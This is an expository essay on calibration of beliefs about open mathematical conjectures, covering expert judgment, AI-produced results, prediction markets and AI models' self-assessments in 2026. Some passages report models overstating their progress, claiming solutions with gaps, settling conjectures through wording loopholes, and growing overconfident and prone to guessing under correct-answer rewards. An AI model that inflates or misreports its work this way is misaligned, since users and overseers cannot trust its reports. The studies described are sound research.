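Any of these levels of confidence would have scored worse than always answering 50%. How much this counts against the experts depends on their probabilities, which they never gave, and "most expected it" is consistent with either 70% or 90%. If each of the four expected statements independently had a 90% chance of being true, at least three would be false only about once in 270 times. At 70%, this would happen about 8% of the time, which is unlucky but not extraordinary.

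The six problems are also a poor sample. They are on the list because they were famous and an AI could solve them, and a surprising answer makes a result even more famous.

### The October 2026 release

A larger collection looks better for the experts. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so the papers cover about 9% of them.

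Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release four days later:

- The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and settle special cases of another 27%.
- 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples.
- 42% of the results have a complete Lean certificate.
- OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three preprints because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on a construction from that paper.

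Other counts differ. For its Chinese-language survey, *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), 机器之心 searched the abstracts and found about 50 results (13%) that mention a disproof or a counterexample. It also found that about 60% of the results come with some Lean code, a looser standard than a complete certificate. The true number of disproofs could be above 78, because Leech and colleagues count only counterexamples, and a general argument can also refute a statement.

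As a rough exercise, suppose that the 78 counterexamples each refuted something experts believed and the other 294 results each confirmed something they believed. The mean Brier score would then be 0.174 for a credence of 0.7 in every statement, 0.178 for 0.9, and 0.206 for 0.99. All of these are better than the 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. The exercise somewhat overstates the experts' accuracy, since many of the results settle only special cases or answer questions on which nobody had a strong view.

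The share of disproofs also varies by field. 机器之心 notes that proofs dominate in most areas, with algebra and operator algebras as exceptions where disproofs do. Several of Irving Kaplansky's mid-twentieth-century conjectures turned out to be false, but the release confirmed Erdős's conjecture that a set of positive whole numbers contains arbitrarily long evenly spaced sequences if the sum of their reciprocals is infinite.

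The truth of one conjecture can be a poor guide to the truth of a closely related one. *Guess Which Way?* recalls that most people seemed to believe four colors are enough for any flat map, and that in 1975 Martin Gardner could publish a map that supposedly needed five as an April Fools' joke. A proof that four are enough followed in 1976. Hugo Hadwiger had proposed a generalization in 1943. It says that if a network needs t colors to give connected points different colors, then deleting parts of it and merging connected points can reduce it to t points that are all connected to one another. Mathematicians had proved this for small t, but the October release contains arbitrarily large counterexamples, with a Lean certificate.

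These figures don't determine the share of true statements among the 4,000 problems. If 294 are true, 78 are false and the rest are open, the share could be anywhere from 7% to 98%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about which statements get settled. The 79% among the settled results would correspond to about 88% among all the problems if false statements were twice as likely to be settled as true ones, and to about 65% if true statements were twice as likely to be settled.

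### OEIS Open

Most announcements of AI results in mathematics omit how many problems the AI tried and failed to solve. Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, built the benchmark OEIS Open in August 2026 partly to fix this. It consists of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which lists sequences of whole numbers and what people know or suspect about them.

An earlier research team started with 2,649 open conjectures from the encyclopedia. It asked Google's model Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting but not famous, and used an agent based on Gemini to write them in Lean. Technical problems ruled out eight, leaving 492. An AI model attempting a conjecture has a few simple tools and a spending limit. It can submit a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so it can succeed even when the conjecture is false.

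With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On a random subset of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200 each, the best model, Claude Fable 5, settled 44%. Each tenfold increase in spending added roughly ten percentage points, with no clear sign of leveling off. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference.

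Adamczewski lists the most expensive results and marks each as proved or disproved. Of the top 24, 17 were proved and 7 were disproved. The five most expensive, at $86 to $130 each, were all proved. This is consistent with counterexamples being cheaper to find than proofs, though five cases are weak evidence.

The split also depends on who proposed the conjectures. Peter Bala proposed 11 of the 24, and most of these are variations on one idea, that two terms of a sequence leave the same remainder when divided by a certain power of a prime. Ten of Bala's 11 are true. Of the other 13, seven are true and six are false. Treating all 24 as separate tests of mathematicians' judgment would therefore partly mean counting the same idea ten times. The full set is similarly uneven, since Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of it.

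Several of the disproofs show how far a pattern can hold before it fails. In 2015 Sun considered the ways of writing a number n as the count of primes up to k(k + 1) plus the count of primes up to m(m + 1)/2, where k and m are positive whole numbers. He conjectured that every n above 2 has at least one way, and that only 1, 4 and 6 have exactly one. But 51,156 also has exactly one, with k = 16 and m = 1,119. Another of Sun's conjectures, from 2013, fails at n = 550,172. People who propose such conjectures usually check small cases first, which removes the easiest counterexamples before anyone else sees the statement. This is a reason to doubt that false conjectures always get settled sooner.

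The 345 conjectures that remain open could each be true or false, so the share of true statements in the full set could lie anywhere in a range 70 percentage points wide. The split among the 147 settled conjectures may also change as spending on models increases. If cheap counterexamples turn up first, the base rate of true statements will be lower when calculated at $50 per conjecture than at $200.

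### How belief directs effort

The unit distance conjecture illustrates another source of bias. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* argues that mathematicians generally tried to prove the conjecture because most of them expected it to be true. The counterexample uses algebraic number theory, which specialists in the problem had little reason to know. The essay suggests that an algebraic number theorist who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one.

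That last claim may be too strong. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture. So at least one person with suitable training did look, though one failed attempt is weak evidence of what a sustained search would have found.

Researchers rarely describe how they divide their time, but a few did in Gasarch's polls. András Salamon, who thinks that P ≠ NP, wrote in 2019 that he aimed to spend one working day in ten on the consequences of P = NP. Ron Fagin reported in 2002 that he had produced at least two proofs that NP differs from the related class co-NP and at least two that the classes are equal, all of them wrong. Researchers can therefore work against their own beliefs, but Salamon's nine-to-one split is probably more typical than Fagin's even one.

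The percentage of settled conjectures that are true can depend heavily on how mathematicians divide their effort between proofs and refutations. Suppose that 80% of a large set of conjectures are true, and that within a decade mathematicians would prove 10% of the true ones if they all worked on proofs, or refute 50% of the false ones if they all worked on refutations. Suppose also that results are proportional to effort. If 90% of the effort goes into proofs, they prove 9% of the true conjectures and refute 5% of the false ones, so about 88% of the settled conjectures are true. If they divide the effort equally, they prove 5% and refute 25%, so only about 44% of the settled conjectures are true. The conjectures are the same in both cases, but mathematicians would look like excellent judges in the first, partly because they put little effort into refutations.

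One-sided effort also changes which conjectures remain open. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 conjectures are true, and that mathematicians prove 400 of the true ones and refute 10 of the false ones. Then 98% of the settled conjectures are true, but only 68% of the 590 open ones are. An AI system that tries to both prove and refute the open conjectures will find many more refutations than the past record suggests. This could partly explain why so many famous statements turned out to be false in 2026, but nobody can tell how much it explains without records of what the systems tried in each direction.

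### What would settle the question

Testing whether mathematicians' confidence is well placed would require recording their credences in advance on a random sample of conjectures from a defined collection. OEIS Open already supplies much of what this study needs. Its Lean statements are fixed, failed attempts count, and models can prove or disprove each statement. Adamczewski also recorded who proposed nearly every conjecture and when, but not how confident the proposer was.

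Researchers could draw 100 open conjectures, ask mathematicians and AI models for a credence in each, and publish the answers before starting work. They could then put equal effort into trying to prove and to disprove each conjecture. Suppose the mathematicians gave 0.9 to all 100, and all were eventually settled, but only 80 were true. If the conjectures were independent and the mathematicians were calibrated, 80 or fewer would be true less than 1% of the time. To keep the conjectures reasonably independent, the researchers should limit how many come from one person or follow one pattern.

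Settling all 100 conjectures is the harder part. The best model reached 44% with $200 per conjecture. At that rate, 56 of the 100 would remain open, and most of the question would be unanswered. The researchers could still report how the share of disproofs changes as spending rises, which would show whether the easy cases differ from the hard ones.

An answer based on OEIS Open would apply mainly to conjectures like those in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). For 47% of the conjectures in OEIS Open, the underlying sequence's entry lists no links or references, so few people can have held strong opinions about them. Mathematicians might be well calibrated on such statements and still be overconfident about conjectures they have spent decades trying to prove.

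## Forecasts of when an open problem will be settled

Few people recorded a probability that the conjectures settled in 2026 were true, but many had forecast when they would be settled. On forecasting platforms, most questions about open problems concern dates. *Gambling on the Riemann Hypothesis* points out that a bet on a conjecture needs a deadline, so in practice it becomes a bet that somebody will prove the conjecture by a given year.

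Such a forecast mixes beliefs about the mathematics with beliefs about people, money and machines, so a predicted date is weak evidence of whether the forecaster believes the conjecture. The date depends heavily on how much effort the forecaster expects. The title of Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* describes the Riemann hypothesis before AI systems took it up. *Are mathematicians just not trying hard enough?* discusses whether a prize of $100 million, rather than the existing $1 million, would have led to a proof. Machines could try at little cost, but early attempts were discouraging. In the summer of 2026, a few months before the proof, a team at Anthropic asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, and it quickly gave up and turned to a similar-sounding question, according to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve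 the thorniest problem in math*.

### Scoring a date

A complete date forecast is a probability distribution over time. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln f(t), where t is the date the event happened and f(t) is the probability per year the forecaster assigned to that date. Someone who spreads 25% evenly over five years assigns 5% to each year and gets a penalty of 3.0 if the event happens in any of them. Measuring time in months instead of years would add ln 12, or about 2.5, to everyone's penalty, so only the differences between penalties matter. Metaculus also scores date forecasts by the logarithm of this density.

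Newspapers and blogs usually quote a forecast's median date, which can make the forecast look worse than it was. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave September 2031 as the median date for the solution of the next Millennium Prize Problem. The forecast and its quartiles, October 2028 and February 2036, appeared beside the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8, 2026, five years before the median date. The table shows what the forecast would score if each quarter of the probability were spread evenly over its period.

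| Date of the solution | Probability | Probability per year | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to September 2028 | 25% | 8.7% | 2.44 |
| October 2028 to August 2031 | 25% | 8.6% | 2.46 |
| September 2031 to January 2036 | 25% | 5.7% | 2.87 |

This forecast is penalized no more for a solution in September 2026 than for one just before its median date. The even spread probably understates the penalty, since forecasters may have thought 2028 more likely than 2026. If they gave 2026 half the probability per year that the even spread does, the penalty would rise by 0.69.

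A second Metaculus question asks when an AI operating independently will solve one of these problems and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. When 17 people had answered, Metaculus showed 26.5% before 2030, a median of December 2035, an upper quartile of August 2045 and 7.3% after 2070. Publication before 2030 would give a penalty of −ln 0.265, or 1.33. If the forecasters' probabilities were right, their average penalty over the five periods defined by these figures would be 1.54. Publication in 2027 would therefore give them a better score than expected, even though it would come eight years before their median. All dates before 2030 also count as one outcome, so a forecaster gains nothing by expecting 2027 rather than 2029.

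### Why distant dates get poor prices

People on a prediction market trade the same kind of $1 shares as the traders in logical induction. Someone with a credence of 0.5 expects to profit by buying below 50 cents and selling above it, and such trades move the price towards what traders believe. This effect is weaker when traders must wait many years to get their money back.

For example, a trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere values a dollar in ten years at 68 cents today. If the trader's credence is 0.5, "Yes" and "No" shares that pay in ten years are each worth 34 cents to them. Buying "No" for 34 cents is the same as selling "Yes" for 66 cents, so the trader has no reason to act while the price of "Yes" is between 34 and 66 cents, unless they might resell at a profit before the deadline. With one year to wait, the range shrinks to between 48 and 52 cents.

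The dataset *kalshi scraper*, which covers contracts on the American exchange Kalshi, contains an extreme case. In April 2026, a share that pays if Elon Musk visits Mars before August 2099 traded at about 11 cents. Someone certain that he won't could buy "No" for about 90 cents and earn 11%, but might have to wait 73 years for the payout. Kalshi has offered interest on open positions, which narrows the range of wrong prices that traders leave uncorrected.

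Thin trading makes prices noisier. On Manifold, the market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave a proof by people and AI together a 20% chance after 16 traders had exchanged 282 units of play money, and 8% when the totals had reached 20 traders and 363 units. Kalshi tries to prevent such swings by recruiting firms that must keep offering to buy and sell. Its *Initial Market Maker Program* gives more efficient prices as the reason.

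Platforms where forecasters stake nothing have a different weakness, which is that people forget to update their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that many Metaculus users do not keep their numbers current, so the displayed date lags behind what forecasters believe. A few new forecasters can also move the displayed forecast. On the question about an AI's published proof, the probability Metaculus showed for before 2030 fell from 39.3% with 14 forecasters to 26.5% with 17.

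The date also depends on what counts as settled. The Lean community certified the Riemann proof a day after its release on November 20, 2026, but the Manifold market above requires a journal's approval. Another market, *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, requires approval from the Clay Mathematics Institute, whose rules call for two years to pass after publication. Two forecasters who predict the same proof on the same day could therefore correctly give settlement dates more than two years apart.

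### Forecasting from a conjecture's age

A crowd's forecast is easier to judge next to one that uses no mathematical knowledge. Laplace's rule of succession treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by regarding every value of that chance as equally likely. After n years without an answer, the chance of one in the next m years is

m/(n + m + 1).

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so by 2026 it had been open for 167 years (n = 167). The rule gives a chance of 1/169, or about 0.6%, that it will be settled in the following year. The chance that it will have been settled reaches one half after another 168 years, in 2194.

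The forecaster Nuño Sempere began testing the rule in 2023 on a list of 206 conjectures, by recording when each was posed and waiting to see how many would be settled. The test is sensible if the conjectures are settled independently of one another. For 200 conjectures that are each 98 years old, the rule gives each a 1% chance of being settled in the next year, so about two should be. If the outcomes were independent, ten or more would be settled in a single year less than once in 20,000 years. But if a machine made all the problems ten times easier, about twenty would be settled at once. The list would then be closer to one observation of how fast mathematics was moving that year than to 200 separate trials.

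In 2012, Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette fitted a curve to the time that past conjectures had waited for a proof. They could not reject the simplest model, in which an open conjecture has a constant 1% chance of being proved each year, implying an average wait of 100 years. They also warned that their list was incomplete and that growth in the number of mathematicians hid the true pattern of waiting times.

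Their warning matters more than the fitted number, because a change in the rate of progress ruins the forecast. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of a proof reaches one half after 69 years. Suppose instead that the rate starts at 1% a year and doubles every year. The chance reaches one half when the accumulated rate equals ln 2:

0.01 × (2ᵗ − 1)/ln 2 = ln 2.

The solution is t = 5.6 years. If the rate doubles every six months, the wait falls to 3.3 years. No one could have distinguished these cases from the constant-rate case using only the record from before the doubling began.

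### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2025, the Metaculus forecast listed beside isinlor's question gave December 2059 as the median date for the Riemann hypothesis, based on 21 forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, the projected date on another Metaculus question was still in the 2040s in July 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture that month. Häggström recounts that the median stood at 2035 days before November 20, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier.

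*An AI human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem* records some closer guesses, made in a conversation with the founders of Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics. The guesses were that Navier–Stokes might be settled in 2026 and Riemann perhaps in 2029. The first guess had the right year and the second was three years too late. But with enough people guessing, somebody was bound to be close, and people remember the close guesses.

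Claude gave the lowest forecast. Asked by a user for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and added that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz reports that Claude later named its biggest error as failing to consider why anyone would ask. People are much more likely to ask about the next 40 days if something has just happened. If the chance was 1% beforehand, and an announcement makes such a question twenty times as likely, being asked should raise the chance to about 17%.

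To allow comparison with Claude's answer, the table converts each median date into a probability for a 40-day period. The conversion assumes a constant rate from November 2026 onwards and treats Tao's 2050 as a median, which it may not have been.

| Forecast | Chance in 40 days | Logarithmic score if the proof comes |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 2035 | 0.89% | 4.7 |
| Median of 2050 | 0.32% | 5.7 |
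| Median of December 2059 | 0.23% | 6.1 |
| Constant 1% a year | 0.11% | 6.8 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.07% | 7.3 |
| Claude's answer | 0.05% | 7.6 |

Claude's answer is close to what Laplace's rule gives for a conjecture of that age. At that rate, it would take about 150 years for a proof to become more likely than not. Given the results of that summer and autumn, Claude's answer was a poor estimate even without the hint in the question. If the rate is assumed to be constant, the Metaculus crowd did considerably better.

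That reading may be wrong. A bell-shaped forecast centered on the middle of 2035, with a standard deviation of three years, has the same median but gives the 40 days a probability of only about 0.03%. Its penalty would be 8.2, worse than Claude's. Both distributions fit the median, so the median alone cannot show how badly the forecasters did. A large penalty would not prove that they were miscalibrated either, since almost any sensible distribution over decades gives a low chance to a particular 40 days. The slow movement of the date is stronger evidence. OpenAI's release of October 6 included a paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. Six weeks later, forecasters still put the median nine years away.

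Outsiders could not have avoided part of the surprise. Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarizes, starts with OpenAI's announcement of a related result on October 6 and ends with the generalized Riemann hypothesis on November 16. For four days before the proof was announced, the public was forecasting the date of a proof that a few people had already seen.

### P versus NP on Kalshi

Within a week of the proof, the price of a Kalshi contract on someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 rose from about 5% to over 50%, according to the writer Patrick McKenzie, whom Mowshowitz quotes. A year earlier, the median Metaculus forecast for when the problem would be resolved was September 2072.

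Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he thinks the old price of 5% was too low and has no strong opinion on the new price for 2028. He considers the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low, and the price for settlement before 2027 too high at 16% with 37 days to go.

A rise from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. The week's news justifies that rise only if it was 19 times as probable given that P versus NP will be settled before 2028 as given that it won't be. If the price should already have been 15%, the factor falls to less than 6. On that view, much of the jump corrected an old mistake, and the Riemann proof only drew attention to it.

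The size of the jump alone does not show that the traders forecast badly. If prices are calibrated, half of the contracts that reach 50% end up paying. Contracts priced at 5% pay one time in twenty, so at most one in ten of them can reach 50%. Jumps like this should happen occasionally.

The prices for different dates can be checked against each other without knowing anything about P versus NP. If the chance of settlement was 16% in the last 37 days of 2026 and 50% before 2028, then the chance during 2027, given no answer by the end of 2026, was about 40%, or about 5% per 37 days if spread evenly. Traders therefore priced settlement as about three times as likely in the last 37 days of 2026 as in a 37-day period of 2027, although AI systems were improving. This supports Mowshowitz's complaint about the shortest contract. The low prices for distant years may partly reflect the cost of tying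 up money.

The one good reason the near date might deserve a high price is that somebody may already have a proof. McKenzie cited the lack of a better "whisper network" as a reason for not trading. *Prediction Markets Redux* mentions a US soldier who made $400,000 on another market using classified knowledge of a raid in Venezuela, and argues that insider trading probably improves predictions, even if it cheats other bettors. After a week in which a finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis had sat unannounced, traders could reasonably suspect a second one. But a false rumor of a proof could produce the same price.

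### One cause behind many misses

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) noted on November 20 that three major results had appeared on the same day. Alpöge had worked on all three, with heavy use of AI. Anyone who had forecast late dates for all three problems would have three bad scores, but largely for the same reason.

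A simple model shows how much dependence between problems matters. A forecaster gives each of 20 problems a 5% chance of being settled within a year, and six are settled. If the problems were independent, the probability of six or more being settled would be about one in 3,000, and the forecaster would look very overconfident. Suppose instead that the 5% was an average over two scenarios, a 90% chance of slow progress, in which each problem has a 2% chance of being settled, and a 10% chance of a leap in AI, in which each has a 32% chance. The probability of six or more is then about 6.6%, or one in 15. The scores on the 20 questions are the same in both cases, because the forecaster gave 5% for each problem and never had to say how the outcomes were related.

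Successful forecasts need the same discount. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question by the users clearthis and Caracoa, had a deadline of July 2025, and its median forecast in November 2024 was 1%. The price on a similar Manifold market of the same name was at one point 8%, and traders gave 1% to an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2025. None of these things happened, so the two forecasts of 1% get logarithmic scores of 0.01 and the 8% gets 0.08. But all three outcomes had the same cause, that AI was not yet good enough, so together the forecasts amount to little more than one correct forecast. Over many independent questions of this sort, forecasting 8% would score better than forecasting 1% if more than about one in 29 came true, and three related outcomes cannot show whether that is so.

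The discount has limits. People could revise their forecasts after the Jacobian counterexample in July, the Navier–Stokes announcement in September and the October release, and those who barely changed them made a further mistake each time. Problems also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to AI. Häggström discusses the suggestion that the Riemann hypothesis may have been easier than expected. He quotes a reply from Nate Soares, who granted this but answered that better AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected. If the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, part of the error was specific to that problem. The misses of 2026 are strong evidence that forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, and much weaker evidence about their judgment of particular problems.

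Platforms could separate the two by asking about connections directly, as one Manifold market already does. It is on whether the first valid proofs of the Collatz conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis will appear within 12 months of each other, and all bets are cancelled if nobody proves either by 2050. (The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1.) If each problem had an independent 1% chance of being proved per year, a proof of one would be followed by a proof of the other within a year only about 1% of the time. The market price was 45%. Only 12 people had traded, but they evidently expected the two answers to have a common cause.

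## What AI models know about the statements they try to prove

In 2026 most forecasts about open problems were in effect guesses about what AI systems would do. A model working on a conjecture can also estimate three different probabilities itself: that the conjecture is true, that the model will prove or refute it, and that the proof it has just written is correct.

A model can be confident that a conjecture is true and still doubt that it can find a proof. Once it has written a proof, its credence in the conjecture must be at least as high as its credence that the proof is correct, because a correct proof makes the conjecture true. For example, if a model gives its proof a 0.6 chance of being correct, and would still give the conjecture 0.75 after finding a mistake in the proof, its credence in the conjecture should be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9.

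Research on such numbers goes back to two papers from 2022. One trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, and the other found that language models can mostly judge whether their own answers are correct. Most later work has also been about a model's confidence in its own answers, but two studies from the autumn of 2026 gave models open conjectures.

### One hundred conjectures in geometric analysis

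In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra could predict its own success in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study shapes such as soap films. They chose this field because some of them work in it.

On August 12, 2026, the model was asked to list 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or refuting in one or two focused sessions, half of them little known and half fairly well known. It gave each a probability between 0.50 and 0.99. It then worked on all of them until September 1, with access to the literature, computing tools and parallel copies of itself. A separate copy checked each claimed solution, and every accepted solution received a Lean certificate. To check that the Lean statements matched the conjectures, one model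 translated them back into English and another compared the translations with the original conjectures.

Thirteen of the 100 entries were not fair tests. Eight had been solved before the model gave its probabilities, two of them by the model itself while it was compiling the list. For five of the eight, the model did not know about the published solution and gave probabilities of only 0.50 to 0.65. Three other entries did not state a clear true-or-false question. In two more, the model's answer relied on a mistake in the wording. One of these allowed a parameter to be 0, which made the equation in the conjecture hold automatically. The model settled 9 of the remaining 87 conjectures.

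| Stated chance of settling it | Conjectures | Mean stated chance | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 (5%) |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 (5%) |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 (18%) |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 (38%) |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The model's probabilities added up to about 54 expected successes. If they had been right and the conjectures independent, the chance of nine or fewer successes would have been about 1 in 10^24. The mean Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. The expected calibration error was 0.513. This is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate within each confidence band, weighted by the number of conjectures in the band.

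The stated probabilities did contain some information about which conjectures the model settled. In a randomly chosen pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher probability about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Khaitan and colleagues call this a useful ranking. The model settled 24% of the 17 conjectures with a probability of at least 0.75, compared with 7% of the rest.

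Murphy's decomposition makes the ranking look less useful. With the five bands as groups, reliability is 0.267, resolution 0.010 and uncertainty 0.093, so almost all of the avoidable penalty comes from probabilities that are too high. Giving 0.10 to every conjecture would have scored 0.093. Replacing each probability with the success rate of its band would have lowered this only to 0.083, and nobody could have known those rates beforehand.

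Even that small gain is uncertain, because five of the nine successes came from just two arguments. One settled two linked conjectures about magnetic fields, and the other settled three about a single family of surfaces. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled the problems in related groups, the 95% interval for the ranking measure ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from chance. The model may also have worked harder on the conjectures it rated highly. Khaitan and colleagues do not report how much effort it spent on each problem or the exact prompts they used.

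The overconfidence is much better established than the ranking, but the request may have increased the overconfidence. The model had to find 100 conjectures with a chance of at least 50%, and nearly half of the 87 were in the lowest band allowed. It might have answered 0.2 if it had been free to. It is also unclear how much time the forecasts assumed, since the original list referred to several weeks of work by an investigator and the study describes one or two sessions. This difference could have made an honest forecaster somewhat too optimistic, though hardly by a factor of six.

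A more basic cause was that the model often mistook a promising first step for most of a proof. It gave a probability of 0.85 to a conjecture about the stability in hyperbolic space of a catenoid, the shape of a soap film between two rings. It then reduced the conjecture to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities, but did not prove both. Mathematicians make the same mistake, and most of the work can remain after such a reduction.

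Each of these probabilities is a forecast that a conjecture will be settled, whether by proof or refutation, and not a credence that it is true. The model gave 0.55 to a conjecture that bounded the area and genus of certain surfaces, and then refuted it. The Brier score is 0.20 if 0.55 is read correctly as a forecast of settlement, but 0.30 if it is misread as a credence in the conjecture. For the 75 conjectures still unsettled at the end of the study, there is no record of whether the model thought they were true.

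### Two hundred conjectures drawn at random

A model that picks its own problems may pick unusual ones. To avoid this, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints for *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, filtered out those that seemed already settled, and drew 200 papers at random, with one conjecture from each.

Each conjecture went first to GPT-5.6 Sol. The unresolved ones then went to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those still unresolved went to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The first prompt instructed the model to return one of three verdicts (proof, counterexample or unresolved) and not to assume that a conjecture was true. It also warned that a claimed solution with a gap was far worse than an honest admission of failure. The verdict is a crude version of the third number, confidence in a finished proof, because it shows only whether that confidence was high enough.

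| Attempt | Conjectures tried | Claimed proofs | Claimed counterexamples | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 | 75 |

Nobody knows how many of the 125 claimed solutions are valid. Each solution went for review to a new copy of the model that had produced it, and 84% passed, including all 17 from the last attempt. Jenne and colleagues looked through the reviews for obvious problems but did not ask experts to check the mathematics, and they warn against reading the 84% as a rate of solved problems. This evidence of validity is weaker than that in OEIS Open or the 100-conjecture study, where Lean checked the accepted proofs.

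The 84% pass rate is compatible with very different shares of valid solutions, depending on how well the reviewer spots errors. If the reviewer passes 95% of valid solutions and half of invalid ones, about 76% of the solutions are valid. If it still passes 95% of valid solutions but also 80% of invalid ones, only about 27% are valid. The second case can't be dismissed, because a copy of the same model may well overlook its own mistakes.

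A valid counterexample may also tell us little if the conjecture is badly stated. The counterexamples included a graph with a single point and a group with a single element, which the conjectures were almost certainly meant to exclude. A model reviewer judged that a specialist would routinely try about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two attempts. Finding more counterexamples than proofs, 70 to 55, is therefore poor evidence that most new conjectures are false.

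The failed attempts were hard to judge too. A typical unresolved answer contained five to eight statements with proofs and made a solution seem close, but neither its length nor the number of results in it predicted whether the next model would succeed. One later attempt showed that the main inequality in an earlier one was false. This fits the overconfidence in geometric analysis, where partial results also looked more valuable than they were.

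Before any of these attempts, a model had scored how likely it was that someone could solve each conjecture soon. The scores averaged 0.34 for conjectures that later received a claimed proof and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved, but the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. In both studies, a model's advance estimate was at best a weak guide to which conjectures it could settle.

### Values that guide a proof search

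Some theorem provers estimate their chances of success thousands of times during a single proof. The best-known example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It writes proofs in Lean, where the unfinished part of a proof is a list of goals. Each goal consists of a statement and the assumptions available for proving it. A command may finish a goal, replace it with an easier one or split it into several.

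There are far too many possible commands to try them all. AlphaProof therefore uses a neural network that takes a goal as input and produces a list of promising commands and a value. The value estimates how many more steps the proof will need, with a minus sign, so −3 is better than −12. If a command splits a goal into several goals that all have to be proved, the hardest one determines the value. The search spends more time on branches with better values. The network then trains on the search results and learns which kinds of goals tend to have short proofs.

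These values estimate how many more steps AlphaProof needs to finish a proof, not the probability that the statement is true. A true statement with a proof of 10,000 steps should therefore get a very low value. Testing the values' calibration would mean checking whether goals with a value of −10 take about ten more steps on average. No published study appears to have done this. Such a study would also face the selection problem again, because a goal has a measured length only if the search finds a proof. Leaving out the failures would make the values look better calibrated than they are.

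AlphaProof's success shows only that its values were useful enough for choosing between branches. A search mostly compares goals, so it can work well even if every value is too optimistic by a similar amount. A mathematician deciding whether to wait another day for a proof would need the values themselves to be accurate.

### Why rewarding correct answers encourages guessing

Developers usually train models on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, a program checks the answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the confidence the model gives, so a model that gives 99% confidence for every answer isn't penalized for overconfidence.

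*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, but it still got most of the problems wrong afterward.

The same reward also favors guessing over admitting ignorance. On an exam with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one, a guess with a 5% chance of success is worth 0.05 points and a blank is worth nothing. Adam Kalai and colleagues have blamed this kind of grading for much of the false information that models produce. In their alternative, which Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, the examiner announces a threshold t and deducts t/(1 − t)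 points for a wrong answer. Someone with a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and it pays to answer only if one is more than 75% sure.

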